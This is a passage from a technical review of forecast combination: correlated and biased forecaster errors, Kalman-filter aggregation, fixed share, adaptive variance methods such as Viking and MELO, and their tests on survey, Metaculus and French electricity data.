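Most of the benefit comes from the first five to ten forecasters. At a correlation of 0.8, even infinitely many forecasters are only as good as 1.25 independent ones. Diebold and colleagues also prove that, for groups drawn at random, the formula holds exactly even when correlations differ between pairs, if we replace ρ with the average covariance divided by the average variance.

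Some of this correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen. Errors are measured against the actual outcome, so such an event adds the same amount to everyone's error. The filter's model attributes that amount to the outcome rather than the reports, so a learner who sets R from these errors will overstate the noise in the reports.

One repair is to use the full covariance matrix of the errors, Σ. The best weights are then proportional to the row sums of Σ⁻¹, a formula Diebold and colleagues credit to Bates and Granger. For two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 1.57 and −0.57. The learner subtracts part of the second forecaster's report because that report is useful mainly as a sign of the error they share. The combined forecast has an error variance of 0.54, compared with 1.38 for the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that assume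 independence. But if the errors were independent, the new weights would give a variance of 3.78.

Estimating such precise weights takes a lot of data. With 40 forecasters, the matrix has 820 different variances and covariances, and participants in the US survey stayed for only 15 quarters on average. A simpler option is to assume that every forecaster has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. Equal weights are then optimal, and the learner treats the plain average as a single reading whose variance comes from the formula above.

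Shared errors that last for several rounds are harder to handle. Diebold and colleagues mention a model in which each error is the sum of a common factor, which fades gradually, and a part specific to the forecaster. The learner can add the common factor to the hidden state, but every report contains θ plus this same factor, so the learner can't separate the two from the reports alone. It also needs outcomes or another source without the shared error.

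### Shared bias and old reports

A constant bias is the extreme case of a lasting shared error. If every forecaster is too high by b and the gain is one half, an estimate that starts out correct will be too high by about 0.97b after five rounds. The calculated variance does not reflect this error.

The learner can estimate the bias b from past outcomes and subtract it. If the pool's errors have variance s² around their mean, an estimate from n independent past errors has variance s²/n. The correction therefore helps only if b² is larger than s²/n. With s² = 4 and 16 past outcomes, the bias has to be larger than half a unit.

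Bias is harder to remove when it depends on the true value. In Nash's model of human judgement, people start from what is normal and adjust for each unusual feature they notice, but they misread some features. Their estimates are therefore too close to the norm, especially when the true value is extreme. The best weights for two biased forecasters then depend on the true value, which the learner is trying to estimate. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that the quantity is typical and the forecasters are unbiased.

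Old reports cause a different problem because θ has moved since they were made. As a reading of today's θ, a forecast from s rounds ago has variance R + sQ. With R = 1 and Q = 0.5, a report that is eight rounds old has a variance of 5, so on its own it has a fifth of a new report's precision. The movement also adds the same error to all reports of the same age, so their errors are correlated.

The best fix is to use each report once, in the round when the forecaster made it. In a round without reports, the learner runs only the predict step. If four rounds pass between the 11.06 estimate and the next report, the variance rises from 0.61 to 2.61, and a report with variance 1 then has a gain of 0.72, compared with 0.53 if only one round had passed. If a forecaster repeats an old number without looking at the question again, the learner should not count it as a new reading.

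### Forecasters who know different things

Even when forecasters are independent and unbiased, "truth plus noise" can be the wrong description of their forecasts. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two doctors who each say that a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. One has seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. Someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% sure, but any average of the two forecasts is still 90%.

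The size of the increase depends on the patient's chance before the tests. If it was 50% and the tests are independent given the patient's health, each result multiplies the odds by 9. Together they give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%.

The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. Suppose the outcome is A + B, where A and B are independent with mean zero. One forecaster knows A and predicts A, and the other knows B and predicts B. The best combination is the sum of the two forecasts, which is twice their average. Satopää proves that for accurate forecasters with different information, an average that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast is never fully efficient in practice. A Kalman filter that assumes independent noise always gives such an average, so its estimates will be too cautious when forecasters have different information.

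### Filtering economists' forecasts

Nash tested inverse-variance weights on 326,238 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, drawn from 9,715 surveys of 12 economic variables, such as output, employment and house building, one to five quarters ahead. Each forecaster's variance was the average of their past squared errors, and Nash left out anyone with fewer than two past errors. The filter had no process noise and carried nothing over from the previous survey's estimate, so the study tests the weighting of forecasters but not the tracking of a moving quantity.

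The filter had a lower root mean squared error than equal weights in 49 of the 60 combinations of variable and horizon, tied in seven and did worse in four. The differences were usually below 3%. For output growth one quarter ahead, the filter's error was 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.72 for equal weights. For unemployment five quarters ahead, the errors were 0.89 and 0.91. Nash didn't report a significance test for this comparison.

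The second competitor was the Contribution Weighted Model, which drops every forecaster whose presence has made the crowd's average worse and weights the others by how much they have improved it. The filter did better than this model on average up to three quarters ahead and worse at four and five. The best method at every horizon used the contribution model to select forecasters and the filter to weight them. This hybrid beat the contribution model significantly in 13 of the 60 comparisons and lost significantly in one. With so many related tests, a few of those wins may be due to chance.

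When Nash kept only the ten best forecasters, equal weights beat the filter on average. The best weights for forecasters of similar skill are nearly equal, so errors in the estimated variances add more error to the forecast than weighting by skill removes. For two equally skilled, independent forecasters with normal errors and two past errors each, the filter's expected squared error is 0.67, against 0.50 for equal weights. The estimated weights do better only if one forecaster's true variance is more than about 3.4 times the other's.

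The high correlations that Diebold and colleagues found in the same survey may also limit the filter's advantage. Nash's weights treat the errors as independent, the assumption these data contradict most clearly.

### Political forecasts as a hidden process

*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) applies a moving state to probability forecasts. The team recruited 2,365 forecasters who gave probabilities for 166 political and economic events between September 2011 and May 2013. Each question received about 13.5 forecasts a day, but most people forecast a question only once, so the pool changed daily. The Kalman filter suits such data because it accepts any number of reports in a round, including none.

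A random walk would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1, so the model uses *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. Log-odds can take any value. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2 and 0.99 has 4.6. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so Satopää and colleagues replaced them with 0.01 and 0.99.

For each question, the hidden state X(t) is the log-odds of the event given all the information available on day t. The equations are

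X(t) = γX(t−1) + w(t)

report = b × X(t) + noise,

where γ is a drift factor specific to the question. If γ is above one, the state drifts towards certainty as the closing date approaches. The factor b measures the bias of a group of forecasters, whom the researchers grouped by how expert they considered themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. A group with b below one is underconfident. If b were 0.7, for example, a report of 0.80 would point to a hidden probability of 0.88.

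The reports alone can't determine b, because doubling every b and halving every X would fit them equally well. Satopää and colleagues first set one group's b to 1 and estimated everything else with a sampling method that runs a Kalman filter at each step. They then used questions with known outcomes to find the common scale that gave the most accurate probabilities. All five groups were underconfident, and the most expert group was the least so. The individuals weren't necessarily too cautious, because the average of well-calibrated forecasts based on different information is itself underconfident, as with the two doctors.

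The estimated variances differ a lot between questions. For the ratification of the European bailout fund, the process noise was 0.269 and the noise in one report was 2.43. For Japan's Nikkei share index, the figures were 0.039 and 1.77. With 13.5 independent reports a day, and ignoring drift and bias, the steady gains would be 0.69 and 0.42, so the learner should react much more strongly to a day's reports on the first question.

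The researchers tested the model on questions they had not used to fit the bias and scale. On each day, they combined the forecasts made so far and calculated the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

| Method | Average over days | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with bias and calibration | 0.096 | 0.082 |
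| Filter without them | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Moving average of log-odds with bias terms | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Moving average of probabilities | 0.111 | 0.102 |

The moving averages use exponential smoothing with one rate for all questions. Much of the improvement over the simplest method seems to come from using log-odds and correcting for bias, since a moving average with both is nearly as good as the plain filter. In simulations where the true probabilities were known, smoothing plain probabilities was almost as accurate as the full model when the forecasters were nearly unbiased. The evidence for the filter itself is weaker, because scores varied widely between questions, with a spread of about 0.14, and the researchers reported no test of the differences.

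The model also has no term for an error that all the forecasters share on one question, so a shared error looks like a real change in the hidden state. And it isn't a true online method, because the forecaster has to refit it whenever a new report arrives.

### Jumps instead of a random walk

A random walk with normal steps suits a quantity that changes a little all the time. But news often arrives in bursts, and any fixed gain is then a compromise. With a gain of 0.1, the estimate needs seven rounds to cover half of a sudden jump and 22 rounds to cover 90% of it. A larger gain would make the estimate adjust faster but let in more noise on quiet days.

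Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, look for the most recent *change point*, the moment when the distribution of forecasts last shifted. Their method works as follows:

1. Before looking at the forecasts, assume a 10% chance of a change between any two consecutive forecasts.
2. Divide the range of probabilities into five equal bins, and count the forecasts in each bin before and after every possible change point.
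3. Use Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each point is to be the last change. A point becomes more likely if the counts before and after it differ and the later forecasts agree with one another.
4. Weight each forecast by the probability that the last change came before it, and take the weighted median.

Suppose there are ten forecasts, and the last change came before the first with probability 0.1, just before the sixth with probability 0.7, and just before the ninth with probability 0.2. The first five forecasts then get a weight of 0.1, the next three 0.8, and the last two 1. If there is no clear change point, the weights stay close to those of exponential smoothing.

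Hassoun and colleagues tested Kairosis on 650 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with an average of 893 forecasts each. They scored each method at an early, a middle and a late point in every question. The data don't identify the forecasters, so no method could weight them by skill.

| Weighting of past forecasts | Brier score, median | Brier score, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
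| Equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |

Exponential decay did worse than no discounting. Its memory was only about ten forecasts, which is very short for questions with hundreds. Slower decay would bring the weights closer to equal, so a longer memory should have reduced the loss. The comparison didn't include a Kalman filter, let alone one that works with log-odds and estimates the gain for each question, as the model of Satopää and colleagues does. The results therefore support adapting to sudden changes, but don't show whether change points work better than a well-fitted filter.

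Like the filter, Kairosis goes wrong when the whole crowd is wrong. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which it accurately tracked the forecasters toward the wrong answer. They attribute this to forecasters all drawing on the same incomplete evidence, so that their forecasts reflect that evidence more than the event.

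## How can the weights themselves be tracked when the speed of change is unknown?

To track weights with a Kalman filter, we swap the roles in the model. The weights become the hidden quantity, the forecasts become known inputs, and the outcome becomes the noisy observation. Let z(t) be the list of the experts' forecasts in round t with a 1 added at the end, and let β(t) be a list of coefficients of the same length. The model is

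β(t) = β(t−1) + w(t)

y(t) = β(t)·z(t) + v(t),

where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the products. The movement w(t) has covariance matrix Q, and the noise v(t) has variance R. The coefficient on the 1 is an *intercept*, which shifts every combined forecast by the same amount.

The learner keeps an estimate b of the coefficients and a matrix P with the variances and covariances of its errors. In each round:

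1. The learner adds Q to P, because the coefficients may have moved.
2. It forecasts ŷ = b·z.
3. When the outcome appears, it computes the expected squared surprise, S = z·Pz + R.
4. It adds (Pz/S)(y − ŷ) to b and subtracts (Pz)(Pz)ᵀ/S from P.

Abélès, de Vilmarest and Wintemberger (2024), in *Adaptive Time Series Forecasting with Markovian Variance Switching*, note that the Kalman update is equivalent to gradient descent on the squared error, with a matrix in place of a single learning rate. Choosing Q and R amounts to choosing that matrix.

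Suppose two experts forecast 10 and 12, both coefficients are 0.5, and there is no intercept. After step 1, each coefficient has a variance of 0.01, with no covariance between them, and R is 1. The combined forecast is 11, but the outcome is 14. Then S = 0.01 × (100 + 144) + 1 = 3.44, and the coefficients become 0.587 and 0.605. With these coefficients, the same forecasts would combine to give 13.1, higher than either of them.

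### A bias that every expert shares

A convex combination inherits any error that all the experts share. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, give this as their main reason for using regression. Suppose electricity demand falls by about 10% overnight, while every model still predicts the old level. If two models forecast 50 and 52 gigawatts and the outcome is 46, the best convex combination is 4 too high. Regression could remove the error with coefficients that sum to about 0.9 or with an intercept of about −5 gigawatts.

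Regression can also find negative weights without a separate estimate of the correlation between the forecasters' errors. In the earlier example of two forecasters with correlated errors, the weights were 1.57 and −0.57.

This freedom makes the combination less safe. If two experts have always agreed, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data as well as coefficients of 5 and −4. Both pairs give 20 when both experts forecast 20. But if the experts later forecast 20 and 22, the first pair gives 21 and the second gives 12. Unlike a convex combination, a regression can therefore do worse than every expert.

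### Without process noise, the filter is ridge regression

When Q is zero, the coefficients never move, and the filter reproduces a standard statistical method. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2020), in *Stochastic Online Optimization using Kalman Recursion*, show that for R = 1, the estimate after t rounds minimises

Σₛ (y(s) − β·z(s))² + (β − b₀)·P₀⁻¹(β − b₀),

where b₀ and P₀ are the starting values. This is *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty for moving away from a starting guess. The two agree because each update adds the products of the forecasts, zzᵀ, to the inverse of P, and least squares needs the same running sum. The filter updates its solution after every round without going back to the old data.

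For example, suppose one expert's forecasts are always half the outcome. The learner starts with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1. In the first round, the forecast is 1 and the outcome is 2, so the gain is 1/2 and the coefficient rises to 1.5. In the second round, the forecast is 2 and the outcome is 4. The combined forecast is 3, the gain is 1/3, and the coefficient rises to 1.83. Ridge regression on both rounds together gives (1 + 1×2 + 2×4)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 11/6, which is also 1.83.

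De Vilmarest and Wintenberger also limit how much this filter can lose compared with the best fixed coefficients. They assume that the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, that the inputs are bounded and not redundant, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The outcome need not be a linear function of the forecasts. Their proof has two phases. After a certain number of rounds, the estimate stays close to the best coefficients with high probability. From then on, the leading term of the total excess risk is

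(15/2) d (8σ² + D²) ln(1 + cT),

where d is the number of coefficients, σ² is the scale of the noise, D is the largest error of the best linear combination as an approximation to the outcome's conditional mean, and c depends on the starting values and the size of the inputs. (A small extra term in the brackets shrinks if we make the second phase start later.) The bound holds for all T at once. Unlike the Online Newton Step, the filter needs neither a learning rate nor a known region that contains the best coefficients.

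With eight coefficients, σ² = 1, D = 0 and c = 1, the leading term is about 3,300 after 1,000 rounds and 5,500 after 100,000, or 3.3 and 0.055 per round. The excess risk grows slowly, but the guarantee is weak for short series. It also doesn't cover coefficients that change over time, because it assumes all rounds come from one distribution. With Q = 0, the gain keeps falling, so after several years of data the filter would barely react to a sudden change.

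### Fixed share: switching experts instead of moving coefficients

Online learning represents change as a switch in which expert is best, rather than as drift in the coefficients. The comparator divides the T rounds into segments and uses the best expert in each one. The learner doesn't know the segments or their best experts in advance.

As *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) recounts, Herbster and Warmuth were the first to study this problem. Their *fixed share* algorithm adds one step to exponential weights. After the usual update, every expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others share equally:

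p(k) = (1 − α) v(k) + α (1 − v(k))/(K − 1),

where v(k) is the weight after the exponential update.

The extra step prevents any expert's weight from becoming too small to recover quickly. With ten experts and α = 0.01, no weight falls much below 0.001. If η = 0.5 and an expert near that minimum starts beating the leader by 0.5 per round, its weight catches up within about 27 rounds. Under plain exponential weights, an expert whose total loss is 100 higher than the leader's would need 200 rounds to catch up at the same rate.

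Fixed share is equivalent to running exponential weights on every possible *sequence* of experts, with starting weights that favor sequences with few switches. Ten experts and 1,000 rounds give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, but the learner needs only one weight per expert if the starting weights come from a Markov chain. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) states that the running time is linear in both the number of experts and the number of rounds.

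The same view leads to a regret bound. For losses between 0 and 1, Abélès and colleagues state a general version for any Markov chain. For fixed share and a comparator with m switches, it becomes

(1/η) [ ln K + m ln((K − 1)/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α)) ] + ηT/8.

The best α is m/(T − 1), the comparator's actual switching rate. With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and five switches, the bound is 150, compared with 33.9 for a comparator that never switches. A rough guess at the speed of change is good enough, because if the learner adjusts η, the bound rises only to 161 when α is ten times too small and to 199 when it is ten times too large.

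Fixed share needs no model of how the weights move and handles abrupt changes well. However, its forecasts are still convex combinations of the experts' forecasts, so if all the experts have the same bias after a change, switching between them can't correct it.

### Why the process noise matters so much

In the Kalman model, Q sets how fast the coefficients can move. With a single coefficient on a constant input of 1, the steady gain is about √(Q/R) when Q is much smaller than R, so the memory is about √(R/Q) rounds. The memory is about 100 rounds if Q/R is 0.0001 and about ten if it is 0.01. With seven experts and an intercept, Q is a matrix with 36 separate entries, and each coefficient can have its own speed.

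Abélès and colleagues show in simulations how much a wrong Q can increase a filter's error. The data had three coefficients and two regimes. In one regime the first coefficient moved quickly and the second slowly, and in the other they swapped speeds. A filter given the current Q had a mean squared error of 1.80. Filters that used one regime's Q throughout had errors of 5.09 and 5.52, while a filter that used the average of the two Qs had an error of 1.99.

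The usual method is to choose the constant Q and R that make past data most likely, which works if the future is as volatile as the past. Learning Q while forecasting is harder because a single large forecast error is ambiguous. If the coefficients have moved, the learner should raise Q and react more strongly, but if the observation was noisy, it should raise R and react less. A run of errors with the same sign suggests that the coefficients are moving, but by then the learner has already made several bad forecasts.

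### Three ways to learn the variances

*Viking* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2021), short for "variational Bayesian variance tracking", introduces an algorithm that treats the variances as hidden quantities too. It sets R to exp(a) and the diagonal entries of Q to ln(1 + b), or to zero if b is negative, where a and b follow random walks with small steps. The exact joint distribution of the coefficients and variances has no simple formula, so after every round the algorithm approximates it with a product of three normal distributions.

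The resulting update looks like a Kalman filter's, but to allow for uncertainty about Q, Viking replaces P + Q with its harmonic mean over the plausible values of Q. Suppose P = 1, R = 1, and Q is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The ordinary mean of P + Q is 2, which would give a gain of 0.67. The harmonic mean is 1.5, which gives a gain of 0.60. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger chose the formula ln(1 + b) over the more obvious exp(b) because only the former ensures that uncertainty about Q makes the steps smaller.

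Viking's uncertainty about Q never disappears, so the method doesn't become an ordinary Kalman filter even after many rounds. If the model is correct, a filter whose variance estimates converge to the true values should do better. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger accept this disadvantage in return for robustness. They compared Viking with another adaptive filter in four simulations. Viking with a separate variance for each coefficient did worse when the model was correct and the inputs were independent from round to round, but better in the other three simulations, including the two where the model was wrong. The forecaster still has to choose speed settings for a and b, but these concern the variances instead of the coefficients.

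**A Markov mixture over several values of Q.** The *interacting multiple-model* filter runs one Kalman filter for each of several values of Q and assumes that the true value sometimes switches. It multiplies each filter's probability by the likelihood of the new outcome, then moves some probability between the filters to allow for a switch. These are the steps of fixed share with η = 1 and the logarithmic score as the loss, but here the filters also mix their coefficient estimates before each round, so they don't run independently.

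**Expert aggregation over the variances.** Abélès and colleagues treat each candidate Q as an expert and weight the candidates with fixed share. They average the Qs and run one filter with the result, whereas the usual approach would run a separate filter for each Q and average the forecasts. To score the candidates, the algorithm goes back a few rounds, reruns the filter with each Q from the learner's own estimate at that point, and compares the likelihoods of the latest outcome. It updates R separately by gradient descent.

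In the simulation with two regimes, this method had an error of 1.92, close to the 1.80 obtained when the variances were known. Averaging the forecasts gave 2.52. In tests where the variances followed smooth waves instead of switching, the plain filter with the average Q did slightly better in two of three cases, although it had the advantage of being given R.

The test on real data used French electricity consumption in 2021 and 2022, for the first ten half-hours of the day. The inputs were the effects of temperature, weekday and other variables in a single model, not forecasts from several experts. The "slow" Q came from data for 2012–2019 and the "fast" Q from 2020, the year of the first COVID-19 lockdown.

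| Method | Average root mean squared error over ten half-hours (MW) |
|---|---|
| Filter with slow Q | 883 |
| Filter with fast Q | 872 |
| Average of the two filters' forecasts, with learned weights | 849 |
| Filter with the average of the two Qs | 844 |
| Filter with learned weights on the Qs | 834 |

The last method beat every constant Q in all ten half-hours and beat the aggregated forecasts in six. Most of the improvement came from using an intermediate Q, since learning the weights reduced the error by only another 1.2%.

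Abélès and colleagues also bound the expected regret against a filter that switches Q m times, at order √(mT ln T). The bound applies to a version that draws one Q at random in each round, not to the version in the tests. The proof treats the learner's loss after drawing a Q as equal to that candidate's own loss. This is true only if both start the round from the same coefficient estimates, but in the random version the candidates run independently of the learner.

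### MELO: many memory lengths at once

Wang and colleagues' method, *MELO* (memory-hedged exponentially weighted least-squares online aggregation), runs regressions with many memory lengths and uses an expert-aggregation rule to choose among them, instead of estimating Q.

Each regression discounts old rounds by a *forgetting factor* γ. Before round t, its coefficients minimise

Σₛ γ^(t−1−s) (y(s) − β·z(s))² + a small ridge penalty.

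The memory length is h = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, h is 20 rounds, and an observation 20 rounds older than the latest has 36% of the latest one's weight.

Forgetting is also a form of process noise. In each round, the regression divides P by γ, where a Kalman filter would add Q. The implied process noise is therefore

**Q = (1/γ − 1) P**.

For γ = 0.95, this raises every variance by 5.3% per round. Since Q is proportional to P, it adjusts to the units of each coefficient. But uncertainty grows exponentially wherever the data provide no information. If two experts agree exactly for 100 rounds, the variance of the difference between their coefficients grows by a factor of 169. MELO also adds a very small constant to the variances to make the recursion more stable and responsive. Wang and colleagues chose this constant using data from before the test.

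In each round, MELO works as follows:

1. The base experts announce their forecasts.
2. Each regression combines these forecasts with its current coefficients and intercept.
3. MLpol combines the regressions' forecasts *and* the original ones, using the gradient trick.
4. After the outcome, the regressions update their coefficients and MLpol updates its weights.

This version of MLpol weights each expert in proportion to the positive part of its cumulative regret, without a separate learning rate for each expert. Keeping the original forecasts in the pool protects the learner if the regressions do badly.

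### The cost of a memory that is too short or too long

The theory behind MELO compares each regression with coefficients that change over time in any way at all. The *path length* is the total distance these coefficients travel over the T rounds. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the regression's total loss exceeds the comparator's by at most

**dT/h + h × path length**,

where d is the number of coefficients, including the intercept.

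The first term is the error from estimating d coefficients from about h rounds of data, which is of order d/h in every round. The second is the error from using outdated coefficients. When the best coefficients move, a regression with a memory of h rounds takes about h rounds to follow.

Wang and colleagues derive both terms from an exact formula for the difference in loss in one round. One part of the formula is the squared distance between the regression's coefficients and the comparator's, measured with the discounted sum of zzᵀ. These distances would largely cancel from round to round if the comparator did not change. Each change adds at most an amount proportional to h times the distance moved, because the discounted sum is at most proportional to h. The other part is the squared error times a measure of how unusual the round's forecasts are. With unlimited memory, the total of these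 measures grows only like d ln T, because few later forecasts are unusual. With forgetting, forecasts become unusual again, and the total grows by about d/h per round.

The two terms are equal when h = √(dT / path length), and their sum is then 2√(dT × path length). With d = 8 and T = 746, the best h is 77 for a path length of 1 and 773 for a path length of 0.01.

The path length is unknown, but h doesn't have to be precise, because a memory twice or half the best length raises the sum by only 25%. MELO uses 15 memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.48 times the one before. If the best length lies in this range, one of the 15 is within 22% of it, and using that one raises the sum by at most 2%. MLpol's own regret adds a term of order √(NT), where N is the number of forecasts in the pool.

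The guarantee assumes that the regression coefficients stay bounded, which forgetting alone doesn't ensure. It also compares MELO only with the best single memory length for the whole period, although different parts of the period may need different lengths.

### French electricity through the lockdown

Wang and colleagues tested MELO on the average daily electricity load in France from 1 January 2019 to 15 January 2021. The pool had seven base forecasters: the previous day's load, a ridge regression, an additive model, two methods based on decision trees and two neural networks. They trained these models on data for 2012–2018 and then left them unchanged. MELO added 16 regressions, 15 with forgetting and one without. It received no information about the lockdown. All the models used actual temperatures, so the errors are lower than they would be with forecast temperatures.

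The table gives root mean squared errors in megawatts. "Base" means the seven original forecasts.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | All 746 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best base forecaster | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| Regression without forgetting | 736.7 | 3,212.4 | 878.5 | 1,163.2 |
| MLpol on base | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
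| Best single regression, chosen in hindsight | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| MLpol on regressions only | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |
| MLpol on base and Viking | 634.0 | 1,185.3 | 599.7 | 680.5 |
| MLpol on base and Markov mixture | 636.5 | 1,276.7 | 648.6 | 708.7 |
| MLpol on base and VBAKF | 665.1 | 1,227.4 | 665.4 | 722.8 |

VBAKF is another adaptive filter, which estimates P and R from the recent surprises.

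MELO's overall error is 34.7% lower than MLpol's on the base forecasts. The 56 days of lockdown account for 63% of the reduction in total squared error, the period afterwards for 28%, and the 441 days before for 9%. The smaller gain before the lockdown is still statistically significant. Wang and colleagues resampled the test period in two-week blocks and found a 95% interval of 28 to 112 MW for that gain.

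No single memory length was best throughout. The best regression had a nominal memory of about 1,030 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,370 days afterwards. MLpol shifted its weights accordingly. During the lockdown, it gave the regressions 88% of the total weight, half of it to those with memories below 100 days, while the share of the five trained tree, additive and neural models fell from 41% to 2%. MELO's advantage over the best single regression is 32 MW, with an interval from −3 to 57. This is not conclusive evidence that many memory lengths are better than one good one, but nobody could have known in advance which regression to choose.

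The base models had no data from after 2018, which left more for the regressions to correct. Wang and colleagues' results for TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, partly answer this objection. Even though they reran it every day on all the data so far, its error during the lockdown was 2,943.6 MW. With a daily index of government restrictions as an extra input, its overall error fell to 723.4 MW, still above MELO's. Adding this forecast to MELO, both as an expert and as an input to the regressions, reduced MELO's error to 601.9 MW.

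### Why did the adaptive filters do worse?

MELO's overall advantage over Viking is 24.7 MW, with an interval of 2 to 51 MW. The intervals for its advantage over the other two filters also exclude zero. For the lockdown alone, none of the three differences is significant, because 56 days are too few. Wang and colleagues examined the internal workings of each filter to explain the results.

The Markov mixture responded to the lockdown immediately. Its five values of Q ranged from very slow to very fast change, and by 17 March 2020, the first day of the lockdown, the probability of the middle value had risen to 53%, from 20% three days earlier. On its own, the mixture had an error of 1,086.5 MW during the lockdown, about the same as MELO's. Adding the base forecasts raised the error to 1,276.7 MW. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixture gives MLpol too few forecasts to combine, because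 it merges its five filters into one forecast, while MELO provides 16 separate ones.

Three versions of Viking were run, each with a different speed for the random walk of the variance. During the lockdown, MLpol gave 40% of the weight to the slowest version and 9% to the fastest. The fastest version may have reacted to noise as well as to the real change.

VBAKF had difficulty separating changes in the coefficients from noise. During the lockdown, its average uncertainty about the coefficients rose by 16% at the fastest setting and fell by about 1% at the two slower ones. It treated part of the change as observation noise, which raised its estimate of the noise variance R, and a larger R makes a filter react less to new data.

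The comparison may understate what adaptive filters can do. The Viking versions in this test used exp(b) for the process noise, the formula that the 2021 paper had avoided, and estimated R as a constant. Viking and the Markov mixture each used a single variance for the movement of all coefficients. In the regressions, the intercept reached thousands of megawatts, while the other coefficients were around one or smaller. If the filters used the same units, a variance that suited the other coefficients would have kept the intercept almost fixed. Forgetting avoids this problem because its implied Q is proportional to P.

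### Two datasets with almost no gain

Wang and colleagues also tried MELO on two large industrial datasets. Compared with MLpol on the base forecasts, it reduced the error by 0.30% for temperatures at weather stations and by 0.24% for food delivery times.

They attribute the small gains to the similarity of the base models. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.97 for the weather data and 0.98 for delivery times, compared with 0.43 for French electricity. When all the models make nearly the same errors, changing their relative weights has little effect. Less careful tuning added little diversity. On the weather data, the error of an extra model with default settings was 7% higher, but its errors still correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 with those of the tuned models.

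But correlated errors can be only part of the explanation. An intercept can correct a lasting bias even if every model shares it, so there was probably little such bias. The weather test covered a single month, and neither dataset had a known shock like the lockdown. With only three datasets, the effect of similar models is hard to separate from that of a stable environment.

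## Can regret methods and Kalman filters be joined in one algorithm?

MELO joins the two approaches by feeding the realised errors of several regressions into an expert-aggregation rule. A Kalman filter also calculates the expected squared error of each forecast, and Adjakossa and colleagues use this in place of the realised loss. In their method, *Kalman recursions Aggregated Online* (KAO), every expert is a Kalman filter, and exponential weights favour the filters with the lowest predicted error variance.

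Using the variances that the filters calculate is appealing because realised losses are noisy. Suppose two filters have independent, normally distributed errors with variances of 4 and 5. After 80 rounds, the expected gap between their total losses is still only about one standard deviation of that gap. If both filters calculate their variances correctly, the learner can use them to identify the better filter from the first round.

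Adjakossa and colleagues released a preprint in February 2020. The journal version appeared in *Statistical Papers* in April 2024, according to RePEc's list of Olivier Wintenberger's publications.

### The predicted error variance

Each filter uses the same kind of model as in the last section, y(t) = θ(t)·z(t) + v(t), with any known inputs z(t) and a noise variance of σ². If b is the current estimate of the coefficients θ(t), the forecast error is

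y − b·z = (θ − b)·z + v.

Given the past, the two parts on the right are independent and have mean zero, so their variances add up. With V for the covariance matrix of θ − b, the expected squared error is

S = z·Vz + σ².

KAO runs each filter in a normalised form, with the noise variance set to 1. All variances are then in units of σ², so the matrix in the recursion is P = V/σ². Converting back to the original units gives

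**S = σ²(1 + z·Pz)**.

In the preprint, Adjakossa and colleagues write σ² + z·Pz instead, which is correct for this P only if σ² is 1. The difference can change which filter looks better. Suppose filter A has σ² = 4 and z·Pz = 0.5, and filter B has σ² = 4.4 and z·Pz = 0.2. Their predicted variances are 6 and 5.28, so B is better, but the preprint's formula gives 4.5 for A and 4.6 for B. When all filters have the same σ², the ranking stays the same, but the missing factor of σ² changes how fast the weights move. For electricity loads with a noise level of 800 megawatts, that factor is 640,000.

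The process noise needs the same conversion. Abélès and colleagues point out that a filter with variances σ² and Q makes the same updates as one with variances 1 and Q/σ².

### Competing with the best filter or the best combination

The simplest version of KAO competes with the best filter. After every round, it multiplies filter k's weight by exp(−ηS(k,t)) and rescales the weights to sum to one. Adjakossa and colleagues measure regret in cumulative predictive risk. If every forecast lies within D of the outcome's conditional mean, this risk is exp-concave up to η = 1/(2D²), and the usual proof gives

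**regret ≤ 2D² ln K**.

D limits the distance to the mean, not to the outcome, so the outcomes can be normally distributed and have no upper limit. The bound holds with certainty, whereas BOA's holds only with high probability. KAO works with the risk from the start, so it avoids the extra squared term that BOA needs to convert regret into risk.

To compete with the best fixed convex combination, KAO needs the slope of the predictive risk, which depends on the unknown conditional mean. The predicted variances get around this. For any outcome y,

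(x(k) − y)² = (ŷ − y)² + 2(ŷ − y)(x(k) − ŷ) + (x(k) − ŷ)².

If we take expectations given the past, the left side becomes S(k), and the middle term on the right becomes the excess loss that the gradient trick needs. The term (ŷ − y)² is the same for every filter, so it has no effect on the weights. This leaves a substitute loss that the learner can compute:

**S(k) − (x(k) − ŷ)²**.

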